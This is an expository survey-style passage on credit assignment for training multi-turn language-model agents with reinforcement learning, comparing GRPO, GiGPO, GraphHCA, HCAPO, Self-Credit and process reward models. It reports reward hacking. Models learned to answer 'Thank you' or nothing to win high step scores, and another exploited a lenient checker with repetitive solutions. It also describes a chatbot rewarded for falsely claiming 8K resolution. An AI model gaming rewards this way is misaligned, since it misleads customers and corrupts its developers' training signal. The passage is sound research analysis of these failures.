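A language model that shops online or repairs software works in *turns*. In each turn it writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command, and then reads the result. Dozens of turns may pass before a program checks whether the task succeeded, and that check is often the only reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on how to divide such a reward among the steps that led to it, and gives typical lengths for common tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

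| Test | What the model does | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | writes one solution | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | household tasks in a text simulation; online shopping | 5 to 20 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | 10 to 30 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| SWE-bench | repairs to real software | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

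The model usually reads the whole transcript before each action, so its policy has the memory that the coffee robot lacked. But the transcript leaves out anything the model has not looked at, such as unopened files or unread parts of a database.

### The same credit for every token

Much of this work starts from *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate values. This is expensive for large language models, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) points out that a critic that learns from sparse outcomes has trouble making reliable comparisons between individual actions. GRPO does without a critic. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and every token in attempt $i$ gets the advantage

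$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's final score. Suppose a model has to buy a certain running shoe in size 42, and makes four attempts. All four begin with the same search.

| Attempt | Steps after the search | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the right shoe, chooses size 42, buys | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | opens the wrong shoe, goes back, opens the right shoe, chooses size 42, buys | 1 | +1 |
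| 3 | opens the right shoe, buys without choosing a size | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | opens the wrong shoe, buys | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the detour in attempt 2 more likely and the correct click in attempt 3 less likely, but these errors largely average out over many attempts. Even in this small example, the advantages for opening the right shoe add up to +1, and those for opening the wrong one add up to 0. Like Monte Carlo estimation, GRPO relies on averaging over attempts and is noisy.

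The search adds to that noise. It is the same in every attempt, so its credits sum to zero and the model learns nothing from it, but each attempt still makes the search's tokens more or less likely. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) finds that routine turns add variance to the training signal without adding any expected signal. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a one-turn task. But elsewhere in the survey, Zhang says that no such multiplier holds in general, because the variance also depends on the policy and on how the attempts differ.

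*ProCAP* (2026) points out that GRPO also learns nothing from the outcome when all attempts in a group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about two-thirds of the time.

### Comparing steps taken in the same situation

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns finer credit by finding identical observations across a group of attempts and comparing the returns that followed each step taken there. It then adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

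In the shoe example, three attempts reach the right shoe's page. Choosing a size there led to success twice, and buying immediately led to failure once. Without discounting, choosing the size gets +0.71 and buying immediately gets −1.41, so GiGPO identifies the mistake in attempt 3. But the step before it, a correct click on the search results page, gets −1.22, because GiGPO still scores each step by how its attempt ended.

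Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, deal with this by pooling the attempts into one graph. Each situation is a node, and its value $\Phi$ is the estimated chance of success from there, given how often the model took each action. Three of the five clicks on the results page opened the right shoe, and two of the three visits to that page went on to succeed. The other two clicks opened the wrong shoe, from which the model once went back to the results and once bought. Solving for all the values together gives 0.67 for the right shoe's page, 0.50 for the results page and 0.25 for the wrong shoe's page. The credit for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

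$$\log\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

which is +0.29 for opening the right shoe and −0.69 for opening the wrong one, whatever happened later in that attempt. (The method also discounts each step slightly, so that detours have a cost.) Under the paper's assumptions, the ratio inside the logarithm equals the classical hindsight ratio, and estimating it this way needs no extra model.

GraphHCA then standardises the credits for steps that leave the same situation and adds them to the GRPO advantage. Each credit applies only to its own step and is not summed over later steps, so the model cannot gain more credit by staying in a promising situation. On ALFWorld, where the environment checked success in every case, GraphHCA's success rate was up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than the best other step-level method's.

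The derivation assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current situation, not on what happened before. Suppose the task is to buy the cheaper of two shoes. A model may visit the same product page after seeing both prices or only one, and it is more likely to choose correctly if it has seen both. The graph merges the two visits and gives both the average value, so checking the second price gets too little credit. The coffee robot example shows another form of this problem. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same weakness in GiGPO's matching, and *Gated-BEPO* (2026) warns that some graph-based values are brittle when different situations look alike to the model.

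Step comparisons also seem to work best when added to whole-attempt credit. In ALFWorld experiments with a small model, the granularity paper reports success rates of 85.9% with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Varying the mixture from step to step raised the rate to 96.9%. However, each figure is for the best checkpoint of a training run.

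### Hindsight from the model itself

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses the language model to evaluate its own past steps. After an attempt finishes, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each action it took. This takes only about 8% of the training time because the model doesn't generate any new text. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the average score in the attempt and multiplies the discounted final reward by the result. It standardises this product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

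If four actions have hindsight scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.75. Dividing each score by the average gives a ratio of 0.4 for the third action and 1.2 for the others, so the third gets much less credit for the success.

HCAPO's ratio only approximates the classical hindsight ratio, which divides by the action's ordinary probability instead of an average. Suppose knowing the outcome leaves the model's probability of pressing "buy" at 0.95 but raises its probability of making an unusual search from 0.2 to 0.6. The classical ratios are 1 for the button and 3 for the search. With an average of 0.75, HCAPO's ratios are about 1.27 and 0.8, so the routine button press gets more credit than the decisive search. If a failed attempt scores 0, the hindsight value of every step is also 0, so the method can't distinguish the mistake from the good steps.

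HCAPO still did much better than GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% with HCAPO on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. The final reward came from the environment in both tests. The WebShop attempts were short, at about 8 steps with GRPO and 6 with HCAPO.

HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO was much smaller. GiGPO reached 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld, and with three runs per method, differences of about one point or less could easily be chance. Tan and colleagues also took the baseline results from earlier papers rather than rerunning the methods. The granularity paper cites later GiGPO figures of 75.2% on WebShop and, with an updated training framework and a four-step history window, 95.6% on ALFWorld. Both are higher than HCAPO's main results, although an optional version of HCAPO that spreads credit over neighbouring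 steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. There is good evidence that assigning credit more finely works better than GRPO on these two tests, but little evidence that hindsight is the best way to do it.

### Credit in searches of about 40 turns

In October 2026, Yin, Yin and colleagues at Meta and two universities tested a method on much longer tasks in *Self-Credit*. They trained models to answer hard research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, in a test called BrowseComp-Plus. When the transcript gets too long, the model replaces it with a summary and cites the few earlier turns it rates as decisive. Those citations determine which turns get extra credit.

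A model that can award itself credit might cite everything. Self-Credit therefore compares the citations across 16 attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same step if they returned mostly the same documents. In a successful attempt, the advantage of a cited turn is normally multiplied by 1.5. The factor rises to 2.5 if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite the same step, and falls to 1 if a failed attempt also cites it. In a failed attempt, a cited step gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it. This penalty shrinks to the ordinary one during training.

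The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. During training, the reward was 1 or 0 for the final answer. In the test, another language model compared the answers with the known answers.

| Method | 32-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% (13 turns) | 27.7% (11 turns) |
| GiGPO | 38.2% (11 turns) | 26.1% (7 turns) |
| SUPO, summaries with equal credit | 36.9% (41 turns) | 32.1% (13 turns) |
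| Self-Credit | 47.0% (39 turns) | 40.6% (38 turns) |

The comparison with SUPO is the most informative, because GRPO had no summaries and could not search for as long. Self-Credit beats SUPO by 10.1 points with the larger model and 8.5 with the smaller, a lead of seven or eight questions on a test of only 83.

The model's own citations were not reliable enough by themselves, and such self-assigned step scores can harm training even when the final answer is checked. When Yin and colleagues removed the comparison between attempts and gave extra credit to cited turns in successful ones, the smaller model's accuracy was only 28.9%, lower than with equal credit and summaries. When they kept the comparison but removed the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5%. The model then searched excessively and did not commit to an answer, probably because it over-optimised for the bonus.

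How well GiGPO works depends on the task. It did very well on ALFWorld, where attempts often pass through identical situations. On GAIA, a research test, a small model trained with GiGPO scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 23.4% without training. In open-ended searches the same situation rarely occurs twice, so GiGPO has few steps to compare.

### Learned scores for each step

The methods so far divide up the final score. A *process reward model* instead scores each step directly. In mathematics, people can label individual steps as right or wrong, and PRM800K is a large dataset of such labels. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that Zhang describes, gets labels from the model itself. It has the model continue a solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Doing this for an agent would mean restarting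 its environment repeatedly, so AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each turn.

Labels from continuations estimate the value of a given point, meaning how likely the model is to succeed from there. Adding them up as rewards can cause the same error as in the three-state example, where the agent received more reward by staying in a promising position than by finishing.

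Outside mathematics, steps are also harder to judge. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, but whether a search query was good depends on what it returns and what the model does next. Zhang selected 42 papers for close reading and coded 32 as responding to weak checks on intermediate steps, more than for any of the other five difficulties in the survey. The papers are not a random sample, and the two coders agreed less on this category than on any other.

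How a learned step score enters training matters a great deal. In ordinary reinforcement learning the scores are summed, so ten mediocre steps at 0.6 earn 6.0 and beat three good ones at 0.9, which earn 2.7. If only the lowest score counts, the three good steps win by 0.9 to 0.6. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in mathematics training. Under the minimum rule, the return from step $t$ in a solution of $n$ steps is

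$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst step. Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing.

Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.8. If each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the returns are 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8. Training then makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model can score higher by planning and never calculating. Cheng and colleagues saw this behaviour when training with sums, as the model learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem. If each return is instead the minimum of those scores, all three returns are −0.8.

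They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. When rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. When the minimum reward was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows the best results with the minimum rule.

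| Reward during training | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Learned step scores only | 49.3% |
| Learned step scores, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The second and third results are closer than they look, because the paper's five benchmark results for step scores alone also average 48.3%. Most of the combined reward's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5%. But the combined reward also had the best average for two other models, by two to three points.

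Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the model trained only on learned step scores began to get higher scores from the reward model while its answers got worse. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment of that kind. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The minimum rule may also encourage very short replies, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, and identifying that checkpoint requires testing against known answers.

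MONA also avoids summing rewards across steps, by training each step only on the overseer's approval of that step. This would remove the advantage that a total would give ten mediocre steps over three good ones, but a model could still learn to write "Thank you" if the overseer scored it highly.

Checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable. This is probably the most useful practical result here, because it suggests that a developer can correct a learned step score with fairly few reliable outcomes. The developer still needs some tasks with reliable outcomes, and checks on final answers have loopholes too. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, training collapsed within five steps because of long, highly repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct.

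### What a transcript cannot reveal

Zhang also proves that the text history, the action and the outcome may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an operator working on a task restarts a server exactly when a warning light is on, which is half the time. The log does not record the light, and the task always succeeds. The table shows two worlds that would produce the same log.

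| Warning light | What the operator did | Result | Result of the other action in world A | Result of the other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | restarted | success | failure | success |
| Off | did not restart | success | success | failure |

In world A, restarting is essential when the light is on and harmless when it is off, so on average it raises the chance of success by one half. In world B, restarting is unnecessary when the light is on and harmful when it is off, so on average it lowers the chance by one half. More records would not show which world produced the log, because the log is identical in both.

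The example depends on the operator knowing something that isn't in the log. A model that chooses its actions from the transcript alone, with fresh randomness each time, cannot match those actions to a hidden light. Comparing the model's own attempts is therefore safer than the proof might suggest. The problem is more serious when a model learns from human demonstrations, or when a judge assigns credit from a shortened transcript that omits some of the model's input.

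Researchers can measure an action's effect by restoring the exact situation before it and trying both options. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect under the chosen test conditions. Restoring the situation is easy in a simulator but hard on a live website. A language model's guess about what would have happened is not a substitute unless someone has checked such guesses against real reruns.

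### From checked outcomes to inferred ones

Nearly all the evidence for finer credit comes from tasks in which a program or a known answer determines success.

| Work | Final reward in training | Source of step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | checked by the environment | the model's hindsight |
| Zhu and colleagues | checked by the environment | success rates across attempts |
| Yin and colleagues | checked against known answers | the model's citations, compared across attempts |
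| Cheng and colleagues, step scores only | none | a learned process reward model |
| Cheng and colleagues, combined | checked for 10% of problems | a learned process reward model |

Only the run that used step scores alone relied entirely on an inferred reward, and it ended in reward hacking. That run involved single mathematics solutions rather than multi-turn tasks. Zhang calls credit assignment under learned or soft rewards "largely unsolved".

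A method that works with a checked reward may not work with a reward model. One reason is that GRPO can magnify small errors in the reward model's scores. If a reward model gives four equally good attempts scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, GRPO divides by their standard deviation and assigns advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A pass-or-fail check would have given all four the same score, and so advantages of zero. Some versions of GRPO, such as the one in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leave out the division, so the advantages would be only +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01.

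Systematic errors are worse than noise. The chatbot described earlier gets a high rating for falsely saying that a cheap television has 8K resolution. If a high rating counts as success, attempts with the false claim succeed more often. GraphHCA would give the claim positive credit because the estimated chance of success rises after it. HCAPO would probably do the same, since the model would assign the claim a higher probability given that the customer was satisfied. With Self-Credit, the claim could get the largest bonus if several highly rated attempts cite it. As with RUDDER, better credit assignment would only reinforce the false claim sooner.

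A step-by-step evaluation might not catch this either. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, warns that the step scores used for training and those used for evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An evaluator that also counts the customer's satisfaction as progress would give the false claim a high score.

Zhang suggests using a reward model's confidence to decide how much weight to give its scores when assigning credit. This could reduce the effect of random errors like those in the four similar attempts. But if the customers who supplied the ratings all believed the false claim, the reward model may have high confidence in scores that favor it.
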